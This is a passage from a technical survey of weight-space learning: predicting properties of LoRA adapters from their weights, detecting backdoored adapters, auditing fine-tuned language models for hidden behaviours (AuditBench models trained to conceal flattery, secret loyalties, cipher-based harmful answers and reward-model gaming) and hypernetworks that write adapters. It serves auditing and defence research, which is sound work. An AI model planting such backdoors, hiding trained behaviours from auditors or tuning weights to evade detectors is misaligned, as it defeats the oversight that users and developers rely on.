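The encoder that stored the weights most faithfully made accuracy the hardest to read from its encoding. The choice of token mattered even more for reconstruction. In otherwise identical models, tokens for single weights scored 6.8, while tokens for whole neurons scored 89.4. Reordering neurons was the most useful alteration.

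Schürholt and colleagues report predicting test accuracy, training settings and the gap between training and test accuracy better than earlier methods did, on zoos of networks with a few thousand weights. Test accuracy predictions had little room to improve, since the 56 statistics had already scored at least 0.984 on all four of Unterthiner's datasets.

This encoder reads a whole network at once, so it only works on networks of one size. SANE (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) instead trains the autoencoder to rebuild pieces of a network's weights. The same encoder can then process larger networks and different architectures, and the summaries of the pieces together describe the whole network.

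### One standard form for each LoRA update

Adapters suit this kind of reading because they are small and cheap to make, so a zoo can contain thousands of them for a large model. Their drawback is that the factors B and A are ambiguous. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this ambiguity before any learning starts. For an adapter of rank r, the conversion has four steps:

1. QR decomposition splits each thin table into perpendicular directions of length 1 and a small r × r table: B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A.
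2. Multiplying the small tables gives M = R_B R_Aᵀ, which also has only r × r entries.
3. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits M into Û Σ V̂ᵀ, where Σ lists r strengths, called singular values, from largest to smallest.
4. Multiplying back gives U = Q_B Û and V = Q_A V̂, so that BA = U Σ Vᵀ.

The result depends only on the product BA, so the two equivalent adapters in the earlier example, B = (2, 4) with A = (3, 1) and B = (4, 8) with A = (1.5, 0.5), give the same singular value of √200, or about 14.1, the same output direction of (0.447, 0.894) and the same input direction of (0.949, 0.316). Flipping the signs of both directions would leave the product unchanged, so W2T fixes the signs by a convention. Because the procedure never builds the full-sized table, it took 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for a direct SVD.

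Each singular value and its two singular vectors become one token. One transformer combines the tokens from each weight matrix, and a second combines the results across all the matrices in the adapter.

Each of the four zoos contains between 10,000 and 20,000 adapters. The face adapters modify the image generator Stable Diffusion, and each was trained on 21 pictures of one celebrity. Each bird adapter was trained on a single photograph. The emotion adapters modify the language model Llama-3.2-3B, and each was trained on a single short text. For these three zoos, the reader network must predict which attributes the training data had. The fourth zoo contains 10,000 Llama adapters trained on the same school science questions (ARC-Easy) under different training settings, and the reader network must predict their accuracy.

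The table compares W2T with an MLP on the raw factors and with GLNet, an equivariant reader by Putterman and colleagues (2025) that handles the ambiguity inside its layers. The attribute score is the percent chance that an adapter with the attribute ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 50.

| Task | MLP on raw factors | GLNet | W2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face attributes | 51.60 | 89.53 | 89.64 |
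| Bird attributes | 47.81 | 69.84 | 73.72 |
| Emotions | 49.40 | 47.77 | 61.25 |
| ARC-Easy accuracy, average error in percentage points | 1.29 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

On faces, the raw factors are nearly useless, and the two methods that deal with the ambiguity score almost the same. When Han and colleagues fed raw factors to W2T, its scores dropped close to those of the raw-factor baselines. The emotion score is only a little above chance, so a single text seems to leave a weak signal.

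The accuracy result is harder to interpret because the comparison includes no baselines that use simple statistics or the training settings. The learning rate in the ARC-Easy zoo varies by a factor of 60 and the length of training by a factor of four. An adapter's accuracy may therefore depend mostly on how much it was able to learn, which the size of its update would show. The singular values alone might do nearly as well as W2T, as the layer statistics did in the 2020 zoo.

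### A perfect score from twenty numbers

Shared adapters can also carry backdoors that act only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a poisoned adapter might make a model output "HACKED" whenever the rare token "cf" appears. Someone who does not know the trigger will learn little about the backdoor from running the adapter on ordinary text.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look for the backdoor in the update itself. They take the four attention tables of one late layer (query, key, value and output) and compute five statistics for each:

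- the largest singular value,
- the overall size of the update,
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all of them,
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate,
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme.

The idea is that a simple rule linking a trigger to a response needs only a narrow change. The largest singular value makes up 0.75 of the total when the values are 6, 1 and 1, but 0.375 when they are 3, 3 and 2. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, then classifies the adapter from these 20 numbers.

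Separate detectors were fitted for three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 2 to 3 billion weights), each on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters. None made a mistake when tested on 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters.

This score is weaker evidence than it looks. A detector that wrongly flagged 5.8% of benign adapters would still flag none in a test of 50 about one time in twenty, and on a repository of 100,000 benign adapters it would raise 5,800 false alarms. The test adapters were also made with the same recipe as the training ones, including the two triggers and the shares of poisoned data (1%, 3% and 5%). The benchmark description names the datasets used to train the benign adapters but gives only the trigger and the poisoning rate for the poisoned ones. If the clean data differed between the two groups, the detector could be recognising the dataset instead of the poisoning,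 and Eilertsen and colleagues found that a network's training dataset is easy to recognise from its weights.

The two groups must differ in a large and obvious way for such a simple detector to work. On Llama, kurtosis alone almost separates them, with a score of 0.979, where guessing gives 0.5. The method is therefore useful against careless attackers as a filter that needs little compute. But an attacker who knows the five statistics could try to keep them normal during training, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test this.

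The detector also doesn't show what the backdoor does. A separate analysis of Llama adapters translated the strongest direction of an update into the words it promotes. At 5% poisoning, "HACK" or a variant of it ranked about fifth on average, but at 1% it was usually missing from the top 20.

### Running the target on learned inputs

Probing methods run the target network rather than relying on its weights alone. They feed it learned inputs, called probes, and a small predictor estimates the property of interest from its responses. The probes need not be real data, because they can be trained together with the predictor to draw out the most useful responses. ProbeGen, by Kahana and colleagues (2025), produces all its probes with one shared generator made of several linear layers, which gives them a common structure. According to the survey of weight-space learning by Han and colleagues, this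 helps the method generalize across architectures. The survey also describes ProbeX, which collects responses from hidden layers, and ProbeLog, which represents each output of a classifier by its responses to a fixed list of probes.

Whether probing a network takes less computation than reading its weights depends on the target. In a fully connected network, each probe uses every weight once, so 100 probes take about 100 multiplications per weight. A graph metanetwork that keeps 64 numbers per weight and updates them with one dense layer needs 64 × 64 = 4,096 multiplications per weight in every round. The gap is smaller for convolutional targets because they reuse each weight at many positions. For adapters, probing takes more computation than reading the weights, because each probe has to pass through the whole base model of 3 billion weights, while the adapter contains about 2 million.

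The better method also depends on the property. Probing suits accuracy because accuracy depends on the target's responses, and probing with real test pictures would measure it directly. The optimizer may leave marks on the weights that hardly affect the responses, so probing could miss them. Backdoors are the worst case for probing, because the responses look normal unless a probe contains the trigger. W2T's comparisons include only other weight readers, so they do not show whether a few well-chosen prompts would predict an adapter's accuracy as well as W2T does.

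### Other datasets, architectures and base models

Unterthiner and colleagues tested their predictors, without any adjustment, on networks trained on a different dataset. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one, to measure how well the predictions ranked the networks. It was between 0.85 and 0.93 within one dataset and between 0.60 and 0.80 across datasets. Even at 0.60, about 80% of pairs of networks were in the right order. The predicted accuracies themselves were often far off, because a typical network scores much higher on handwritten digits than on photographs.

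Predicting accuracy across architectures was harder. A predictor trained on the small CIFAR-10 networks, using 14 statistics of the final layer, ranked 216 larger residual networks of three widths. The τ between its ranking and their test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three widths. Ranking the same networks by training accuracy, which is already known to anyone who trains a network, gave 0.83, 0.77 and 0.64.

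W2T passed an easier test. A reader trained on face adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 89.23 on adapters for version 1.5, against 89.30 for one trained on version 1.5 directly. The test was easier because the two versions are closely related and the adapters had the same rank. Han and colleagues also trained W2T only to predict ARC-Easy accuracy, then used its summaries to find adapters for the same task in a mixed pool of 1,296. On a ranking score with a maximum of 100, it reached 99.14 for ARC-Challenge, a harder set of similar science questions. On mathematical word problems it reached 24.97, below the 33.41 from comparing the raw weights.

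The backdoor detector generalizes least, since each model family needs its own. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared 2,104 adapters from all three families, family explained far more of the differences than poisoning did, and the poisoned adapters did not group together. Anyone screening adapters for a new family must first collect several hundred labelled examples, including poisoned ones.

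## Language models that describe a weight change in words

W2T and the other readers that output a number or a label are each limited to one fixed question. Someone about to install a stranger's adapter wants to know more broadly what the fine-tuning taught the model. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to describe this in sentences. In some of these systems the fine-tuned model describes its own change, while in others a separate model receives the weight difference as input and the fine-tuned model never runs.

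### Training a model to describe its own fine-tuning

The task in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is to take a language model M, a fine-tuned version M′ and a question about how they differ, and answer the question in plain language. The paper's method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, has three steps.

1. Make many fine-tuned models whose changes are known. To build one that is fond of Harry Potter, the researchers instruct an ordinary language model to work Harry Potter into its replies, then fine-tune a copy of M on those replies. Each fine-tuned model M_i comes with a question q_i and the correct answer y_i.
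2. Train a single LoRA adapter A. Every training example attaches A to one of the M_i and asks q_i. Training changes only A, to raise the probability of the correct answer:

   loss(A) = −(1/n) Σ log P(y_i | q_i; M_i with A attached)

3. Attach A to a fine-tuned model that played no part in training, and ask the question.

The method runs a model with the weight difference applied and does not give it the difference as an input. The difference therefore affects the answer only by changing the computation that produces the answer.

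Goel and colleagues first tried it on hidden behaviours. They made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which makes the model bring up a particular topic only when a message opens with a trigger such as "Your SEP code is 432". One model compares chatbots to basketball stars when the digits are right and answers normally when they are wrong. They trained A on 4,660 of these adapters and tested it on the other 100, with a language model grading each answer from 1 to 5.

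On Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the average grade with A was 4.76. Asking the fine-tuned model directly, without A, scored 1.21. Asking it 20 ordinary questions and having another language model guess the topic scored 1.38, and did about as well as A only when every question included the secret trigger. The grade with A was also high when the trigger was instead an invisible character at a random position in the message (4.58), and when the adapters had higher rank. When all the weights were fine-tuned, the grade stayed high for Gemma3-4B but dropped for Qwen3-4B.

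The other experiment was about knowledge. Each of 8,860 rank-8 adapters was trained on 100 news stories that expanded on one headline without containing it, and A had to recover the headline. A beat every baseline, including having the model write a news story and then summarise it. But the version of A trained for each experiment was useless on the other's task, as the grades for Qwen3-4B show.

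| Adapter A trained on | Graded on hidden topics | Graded on news headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| News headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Nothing (direct question, no A) | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Goel and colleagues blame the small and uniform training data. They also trained a version to output the three trigger digits instead of the topic. It got none right in 500 attempts across five models, where random guessing would get 0.5 right on average. They suspect that this task is fundamentally harder. A program can check a password against a scrambled copy without containing the password, and a network may likewise detect its trigger in a way that is hard to reverse. Finding the topic, by contrast, only requires some version of the behaviour to appear.

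### AuditBench and a broader training set

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) scaled up the same method to fix the poor transfer. They trained on 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories, mostly built on Llama 3.3 70B. Models in one category answer maths questions correctly only when given a password, and those in another have harmless quirks, such as mentioning tidal pools in every reply. A further round of training rewards accurate descriptions over invented ones.

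Introspection adapters were tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that hide 14 behaviours, among them flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The models were also trained not to confess. A language model acting as investigator chats with each one, uses whatever auditing tool it has, and writes ten guesses. The audit succeeds if any guess matches. With an introspection adapter as the tool, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that uses the model's internals. The lead over the next-best method is modest, and allowing ten guesses is generous, but none of the behaviours came from the adapter's own training set.

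The descriptions tend to be incomplete. Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on nine models that refuse harmful requests in plain text but answer them in a cipher. It revealed the missing refusals in seven of them but never the cipher. Another model had 52 implanted habits that all served one goal, getting a high score from the model that graded it in training. The adapter revealed 16 of the habits but not the goal.

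False reports are the more serious weakness. When the adapter is attached to a model with no implanted behaviour, it tends to describe behaviours from its training set, so an auditor who does not already know that something is wrong cannot assume a description is true.

### LoRAcles: adapter weights as input to a language model

A LoRAcle is a language model that takes an adapter's weights as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAcles*, trained such interpreters for adapters of Qwen-3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B. The model card *LoRAcle* gives the conversion in detail for another base model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, whose internal state at each token is a list of 2,048 numbers:

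1. Split the update to each layer into directions with a singular value decomposition, as W2T does, and keep the 16 strongest. The split covers seven places in each of 48 layers: the inputs of the query, key and value tables, the output of the attention block, and two inputs and one output of the fully connected block. This gives 16 × 48 × 7 = 5,376 directions, each a list of 2,048 numbers.
2. Write a prompt with 5,376 placeholder tokens, followed by the question. After an early layer, add one direction v, rescaled to length 1, to the internal state h at each placeholder: h + ‖h‖v.
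3. Let the base model produce the answer, with an adapter of about 214 million weights that has been trained for this job.

The method works because the directions and the internal states share the same coordinates. Directions from another base model would therefore be meaningless, so each base model needs its own LoRAcle.

Researchers using Diff Interpretation Tuning must invent every behaviour it trains on. LoRAcles avoid this with a self-supervised pipeline, in which De Schamphelaere and colleagues fine-tune adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then train the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents from the adapter alone. In the published training data, each adapter learned from 1 to 22 documents. One adapter was trained on advice about managing asthma, and the LoRAcle must answer the question "Briefly: what was the given model trained to know or do?" Each adapter takes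 little compute to train, with 16 training steps in the Qwen3-Coder version, so the collection could grow to 100,000. Performance improved smoothly up to that size, though De Schamphelaere and colleagues think going further may require changes to the method.

They report the best results so far on AuditBench, and say that LoRAcles are the first tool with non-trivial success at describing backdoor triggers defined by meaning. This does not conflict with Goel and colleagues' result, because their triggers were arbitrary digits. LoRAcles could also describe some behaviours of models whose weights had all been fine-tuned. They say that LoRAcles often hallucinate and describe only the most salient changes, which restricts them mostly to narrow fine-tunes.

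Model cards for Qwen3-14B checkpoints show how much the scores depend on how correct answers are counted. In *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, which varies only the number of training adapters, increasing that number from 2,500 to 25,000 raised the share of AuditBench models with at least one correct answer from 14.3% to 30.4%, and the share of single answers that were correct from 4.8% to 9.8%. A later checkpoint, ceselder's *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, got at least one of six answers right on 48.2% of the models, but only 13.1% of its single answers were correct. According to the same card, grading against loosely worded descriptions of the hidden behaviours inflates scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

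How the training adapters are made matters at least as much as their number. ceselder's *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k* compares two sets of 11,000 adapters that imitate personas. When the adapters were made by ordinary fine-tuning on the persona's replies, the LoRAcle gave at least one correct answer on 52.3% of AuditBench models. When the adapters instead learned to match the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens, the LoRAcle reached 72.8%. It still missed emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad advice makes a model behave badly in general. These figures can't be compared with the 59% for introspection adapters because the base model and the scoring differ.

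### Recovering the document behind an adapter

A one-sentence summary is a weak test because a vague answer can pass. *From LoRA to Language* (Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test using skills, which are documents that instruct a language model in one type of task, such as reviewing code, and can run to several thousand words. Developers increasingly compile skills into adapters to keep prompts short, and the test is to reconstruct the document from the adapter. The score is the share of the original's key instructions that appear in the reconstruction, with half credit for partial matches.

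One study compared several methods on 37 skills, using adapters for Qwen3-8B, and repeated each test with an adapter for the wrong skill.

| Method | Right adapter | Another skill's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the training document closest to the adapter | 26.9% | not tested |
| Learn a map from the weights to a writer's prompt | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Turn the weights into keywords and similar instructions, then write | 22.3% | 1.6% |
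| Run the adapted model, with a small trained writer adapter on top | 38.7% | 1.5% |

The learned map scored 22.7%, about as good as the keyword method. Its score stayed the same when the adapters were swapped, so the score came from generic text that suits many skills. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues estimate that the map passed on about one bit of information per 1,000-token document, whereas naming one of the 11,000 training skills would take 13.4 bits. The weights do contain that much information, because a separate encoder matched all 37 adapters to the right document among 237 candidates, but the map failed to turn them into instructions.

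The 38.7% also reflects favourable conditions, because most of these adapters came from training that stored the document's text, and running them can reproduce it. When Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues fitted adapters only to answers written with the document in view, the same writers recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions. These adapters had still learned the skills, since attaching them restored about half the gain that the document itself gives.

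One method describes an adapter by having an agent run the base and adapted models side by side and write down where they differ. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the base model won 25% of games and the adapted model won 81%. The base model won 58% when given the agent's document, and 52% when given a document written from the wrong adapter, because a capable agent can guess most of what doing the chores well involves.

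To rule out guessing, the researchers trained an adapter to follow a pointless rule of checking the inventory just before the winning move. They then played 60 games with each of several partial versions of the adapter's update.

| Part of the update kept | Games won | Games won with the rule followed |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 90% | 90% |
| Fully connected blocks only | 92% | 92% |
| Attention only | 77% | 7% |
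| Layers 0–8 | 48% | 0% |
| Layers 9–18 | 83% | 52% |
| Layers 19–27 | 50% | 48% |

So the rule is stored in the fully connected blocks of the middle and upper layers, while attention updates alone are enough to play fairly well. Even with the location known, the rule could not be read from the weights. When the strongest directions of the update were translated into words, "inventory" ranked first, but it also ranked first for an adapter without the rule. Translating the average change in internal states while the model ran gave a result specific to the rule. At layer 26, "inventory" ranked first for this adapter and 447th and 5,113th for two others, though the researchers chose the layer after seeing the results.

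### General knowledge of weights, or matching to known descriptions

An interpreter that describes a weight change correctly may have learned in general how changes to weights alter behaviour. It may instead have learned which weight patterns go with which descriptions in its training data, and output the description that goes with the most similar pattern. Even the general kind of knowledge might not count as understanding.

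Swapping the adapters tests only whether the answer depends on the weights. The Qwen3-Coder LoRAcle passes this test on 181 unseen adapters. Its loss per token of the correct answer is 1.80 with the right adapter's directions, 2.49 with random ones and 2.68 with another adapter's. The correct token therefore gets a typical probability of about 17% with the right adapter's directions and 7% with another adapter's. Matching would produce the same pattern. According to the model card, the LoRAcle gets topics right but may attach a fact to the wrong name. This also fits matching, though imprecise reading would look similar.

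Comparing with retrieval is more informative because retrieval only does matching. Seven of the 37 skills had near-copies in the training data. Without them, retrieval fell from 26.9% to 15.3%, while the writer that runs the adapter fell only from 38.7% to 37.3%. That writer does more than find the nearest known document, but it can also use the stored text.

New kinds of behaviour are a harder test for a method that only matches weight changes to known descriptions. Diff Interpretation Tuning failed this test completely in both directions. Introspection adapters and LoRAcles do much better on AuditBench, which would be hard to explain if they were only using a fixed list of descriptions or a nearest-neighbour search. But when introspection adapters are wrong, they report behaviours from their training set, as a matching method would. Shenoy and colleagues found that even a rank-1 adapter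 works to some extent. They think this suggests that the fine-tuned model already represents its own behaviour and needs only a small change to describe it. If so, the adapter does very little reading of weights. Goel and colleagues also leave open whether their method acts on weights or on the internal states that the weights produce.

The two best methods differ in how well they identify arbitrary details that nobody could guess. The agent that ran both models stated the correct arbitrary rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated a wrong one. However, it worked from the models' behaviour, without access to the numerical weights.

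The most direct test of a weight reader is whether it can predict a network's output for a given input. The Qwen3-Coder LoRAcle could not do this exactly, even in principle, because its directions cover only one side of each table. For the query table, for example, they show which inputs the update responds to but not the outputs it produces from them.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether a 3-billion-weight language model could calculate the output of tiny one-layer transformers after receiving all of their roughly 2,000 weights, row by row. On one block of the network, the language model's accuracy stuck at 45%. The block adds its own input to its result, and a classifier that uses only that input and ignores the weights scores 45.1%, so the model had found a shortcut. It reached 99% on unseen networks only after Kabra and colleagues split the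 calculation into five multiplications and used ordinary code for the steps in between.

### A difference is much easier to read than a network

Except for Weight Oracles, all of these systems read a change to a known model. The change is small, and the base model supplies nearly everything needed to interpret it. Sixteen directions fully capture a rank-16 attention update, but a full weight matrix in Qwen3-Coder can have 2,048 independent directions. Describing the whole model in the same format could take 128 times as many tokens, about 690,000, and would still leave out one side of every matrix.

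Shenoy and colleagues came closest to questioning a base model directly. They trained an introspection adapter on a model that already had a hidden behaviour, but did not train the adapter to report that behaviour. When they attached the adapter to the same model, 8% to 10% of the answers described the behaviour, compared with none without the adapter. The figure was 22% to 26% when the behaviour was instead added by later fine-tuning.

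Weight Oracles read whole networks, but only ones with about 2,000 weights. Kabra and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about harmless abnormalities in such networks, such as dead neurons, then tested it on backdoored ones. It distinguished backdoored from clean networks with a score of 0.93, where guessing gives 0.5, although its training had included no backdoors. The score was 0.81 over a wider range of attacks and 0.74 for a backdoor that mostly bypasses attention. At a setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of the clean networks. The score on the wider range of attacks fell from 0.81 to 0.73 when training started from the version that had learned to calculate outputs. Kabra and colleagues conclude that the oracle detects statistical traces that backdoors leave in the weights rather than the backdoor mechanism itself.

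## Hypernetworks that write adapters for language models

A LoRAcle takes an adapter as input and outputs text about it. Other hypernetworks take a text, such as a manual or a task description, and output a LoRA adapter for a frozen language model. With the adapter, the model should behave as if the text were in its prompt. Keeping a text in the prompt uses memory and processing time in every conversation. Fine-tuning an adapter on the text avoids this but needs a training run for each text. A hypernetwork needs one long training run, after which it can make each new adapter in under a second.

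The inputs to these hypernetworks have become richer over time. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) describes a hypernetwork that turns a short task description into small extra modules for a language model. In *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects*, Xiao, Held and colleagues (2023) generated LoRA adapters from a list of a dialect's grammatical features. Text-to-LoRA (2025) maps a task description to a pair of factors, A and B, for each target layer, as Park, Kim and Moon (2026) describe it in *PRISP*. Since 2026, several systems have accepted whole documents.

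### From a document to 21 million numbers

CLIK, the system that Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, writes adapters for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. One pass has five steps:

1. The frozen language model processes the document once. Each layer produces a list of 2,560 numbers for every token, and CLIK blends the lists from all layers using learned proportions.
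2. The generator, which is the hypernetwork itself, sets up a grid of slots, one for each piece of the adapter. Each slot starts from a learned embedding of its layer and another of its position within the layer. The position determines which weight table and which factor the piece belongs to. These starting values are the same for every document.
3. Twelve transformer blocks update the slots. In each block, a slot exchanges information with the slots at the same position in other layers, then with the other slots in its own layer, and then with the encoded document.
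4. The generator reshapes the finished slots into the factors A and B for each table.
5. The frozen model receives a question without the document. Wherever it would compute Wx, it now computes Wx + (α/r)BAx, where r is the rank and α is a fixed scale.

CLIK adapts three weight matrices in the fully connected block of each layer. Each matrix maps between vectors of length 2,560 and 9,728, so its two rank-16 factors contain 16 × (2,560 + 9,728) = 196,608 numbers in total. Across three matrices and 36 layers, the adapter has 21,233,664 numbers, which take up 40.5 MiB at two bytes each.

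The adapter is less than 1% of the size of the tables, which hold about 2.7 billion weights, but it is still a very large output for a neural network. A single linear layer that turned one list of 2,560 numbers into the whole adapter would need about 54 billion weights, more than 13 times as many as the language model. The main design problem is how to produce so many numbers with a much smaller network.

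### Training through the frozen model

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, train their hypernetwork by context distillation. The frozen model with weights θ answers a question x twice, once with the document c in its prompt and once without it but with the generated adapter H(c). Training adjusts only the hypernetwork's weights φ, to make the second answer's probabilities match the first's:

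loss(φ) = average over c and x of KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ + H(c)) )

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. The model with the document in its prompt supplies the correct answers and a language model writes the questions, so people don't have to write either.

As in earlier hypernetworks, the error travels back through the target network, which here is the frozen model. For each adapted table, backpropagation computes a list e, the rate at which the loss changes with each number the table outputs. Leaving out the scale α/r, the gradients for the two factors are:

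gradient for B = e(Ax)ᵀ

gradient for A = Bᵀe xᵀ

Backpropagation then continues from A and B into φ. The frozen weights help to determine e but do not change.

The alternative is to fine-tune many adapters first and train the hypernetwork to reproduce them. *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) partly does this by fine-tuning one adapter for each of 60 task types in one collection and 36 in another, then aligning the generated parameters with them. An advantage is that two adapters can be compared without running the language model. But every training example needs its own fine-tuning run, and different LoRA factors can give the same update. A generator trained to minimise squared error on two equivalent adapters, such as B = (2, 4), A = (3, 1) and B = (4, 8), A = (1.5, 0.5), would output their average, B = (3, 6), A = (2.25, 0.75), which gives an update 12.5% too large.

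*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains through the frozen model but uses known text as the target. The hypernetwork first processes 6 billion tokens of ordinary text, and the frozen model must reproduce each passage from the adapter alone. In half the cases, the hypernetwork does not receive the last 10% to 30% of the passage, so the adapter must help the model continue it. A second stage trains on questions and answers. Charakorn and colleagues report that context distillation generalizes better than training on correct answers.

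In all these systems, a trained hypernetwork can produce adapters for new documents, but only for one base model.

### Designs for a very large output

Text-to-LoRA runs one small MLP many times and joins the pieces it outputs. This keeps the hypernetwork small, but it computes each piece without information about the others. Liu and colleagues argue that this design suits task descriptions, which mostly change a model's style or bring out abilities it already has, but not documents full of new facts. In tests by Charakorn and colleagues, Text-to-LoRA stored documents poorly, which they attribute to its narrow training data.

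Doc-to-LoRA reduces the hypernetwork's output by adapting only one weight matrix per layer, at rank 8. An adapter for its base model, Gemma 2 2B, has about 2.4 million numbers, given layer widths of 2,304 and 9,216. For each layer, eight learned queries attend to the document's hidden states, and an output layer turns each result into one row of A and one column of B. The system splits a long document into chunks of up to 8,000 tokens, generates an adapter for each, and concatenates them along the rank dimension, so a four-chunk document gets an adapter of rank 32. The hypernetwork has 309 million weights.

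SHINE uses the language model itself to produce most of the output. It appends 148 learned "memory" tokens to the document and runs the combined text through Qwen3-8B, which a trained adapter temporarily modifies. Each of the model's 36 layers gives 4,096 numbers per memory token, for a total of 148 × 4,096 × 36 = 21.8 million, enough to fill a rank-8 adapter for all the weight matrices in attention and the fully connected blocks. A four-layer transformer then revises these numbers and reshapes them directly into A and B, without a large output layer. This transformer lets information pass from later layers back to earlier ones, as backpropagation does. By Liu and colleagues' formula, the trained parts amount to about 17% of the base model, or roughly 1.4 billion weights.

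CLIK's slots also exchange information, and Zhong and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their generator, which has 1.01 billion weights, averaged 30.0 across six question-answering datasets. A version of the same size without attention between slots averaged 11.4.

The CLIK paper also compares CLIK with versions of Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE retrained for Qwen3-4B, on the same data and with adapters of the same size. The retrained versions scored 13.6 and 21.2, and enlarging them to about a billion weights raised the scores to only 13.7 and 25.3. CLIK took 39,100 GPU-hours to train, compared with 13,100 and 23,700 for the enlarged versions. But CLIK-B, a variant with a smaller output, scored 26.4 after 10,300 GPU-hours, so the design explains at least part of the difference in scores.

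*MoEGen* (2026) saves storage by keeping a short code for each speciality instead of a full adapter. A router picks a few codes for each prompt, and a shared hypernetwork turns them into an adapter.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and generated adapters compared

The scores in the table come from separate experiments, so only scores in the same row are comparable. Most are F1 scores, which measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer. SQuAD consists of questions about short encyclopedia passages.

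| System and base model | Test | Generated adapter | Fine-tuned adapter | Document in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, Gemma 2 2B | 100 SQuAD examples, as a percentage of the score with the document in the prompt | 86.6 | 65.0 | 100 |
| SHINE, Qwen3-8B | Conversations of 15 questions about web passages (MS MARCO) | 55.6 | 33.0, or 58.5 after longer training | 69.4 |
| CLIK, Qwen3-4B | SQuAD | 46.3 | not compared | 71.1 |

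All three adapters contain information from the documents. Without any document, Qwen3-8B scores 23.2 on the MS MARCO test and Qwen3-4B scores 15.1 on SQuAD. But all three systems do worse on these tests than putting the document in the prompt. SHINE did better than the prompt on some other datasets, such as 2WikiMultihopQA (60.2 against 48.7). It had trained on that kind of question and answer and the prompted model had not, so some of the gain may come from matching the expected answer format.

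The comparison with fine-tuning depends on how long the fine-tuning runs. The fine-tuned baseline for Doc-to-LoRA trained on 100 generated questions per document, which took more than ten minutes, while Doc-to-LoRA took less than a tenth of a second. Fine-tuning on the test question itself, which is impossible in practice, scored 98.8. SHINE made an adapter in 0.3 seconds, but ordinary LoRA fine-tuning outperformed it after 187 seconds of training on ten conversations about the same passage.

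These times exclude the compute used to build the hypernetwork. If each fine-tuning run took 187 seconds on one GPU, CLIK's 39,100 GPU-hours would be enough for about 750,000 runs. A hypernetwork is therefore worth building for a service that handles millions of documents or cannot wait minutes for an adapter.

Another alternative to hypernetworks takes less compute than fine-tuning. A language model can process a document once, save the attention keys and values it computed (the KV cache) and reuse them for every later question. Zhong and colleagues measured this for documents of 2,048 tokens.

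| Method | Stored per document (MiB) | Preparation (ms) | Delay for a further question (ms) | Average F1 on six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache of the document | 288 | 182 | 3.7 | 50.4 |
| Cache cut to 256 tokens (SnapKV) | 36 | 183 | 186 | 39.4 |
| Text cut to a quarter of its length (LLMLingua-2) | under 0.01 | 25 | 46 | 32.9 |
| CLIK | 40.5 | 427 | 3.5 | 30.0 |
| CLIK-B | 2.8 | 204 | 3.3 | 26.4 |

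The adapter is hardly faster than a full cache and scores 20 points lower. Even deleting three quarters of the document's words scores higher. But the adapter saves memory, because it takes up as much space as a cache of 288 tokens, however long the document is. In a batch of 32 questions about 32 different documents, the model also generated text about 60% faster with CLIK's adapters than with the documents in its prompt.

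F1 also penalizes long answers. On SQuAD, the retrained Doc-to-LoRA's responses contained 79% of the words in the reference answers, nearly as many as CLIK's 82%, but were much longer. Zhong and colleagues therefore tested the methods on passages in which one fact, such as a name or a date, had an invented value that the model could not have learned elsewhere. The model gave the invented value 43% of the time with adapters from Doc-to-LoRA, 53% with those from SHINE, 73% with those from CLIK, and 94% with the passage in its prompt.

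### Images, skills and other agents as the source

Hypernetworks can also generate adapters from inputs other than text. Charakorn and colleagues trained a version of Doc-to-LoRA, using only text, to convert the hidden states of Gemma 3 4B, a model that can process images, into adapters for the text-only Gemma 2 2B. They then gave Gemma 3 photographs and Gemma 2 the resulting adapters. Gemma 2 identified which of ten classes a photograph showed 75% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Tencent's HY-WU (2026) generates weights for text-guided image editing, and CLIK's generator adapts HY-WU's design. Other groups have converted code repositories and skill documents into adapters.

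In *Good Agentic Friends Do Not Just Give Verbal Advice*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a hypernetwork for communication between agents. Copies of a language model often work together by writing messages to each other, which take time to generate and process. In their system, TFlow, two copies of Qwen3-4B with different instructions each process the question once, without writing anything. A hypernetwork turns their hidden states into two adapters and adds them in learned proportions, and a third copy answers the question with the combined adapter attached. TFlow discards the adapter after that answer.

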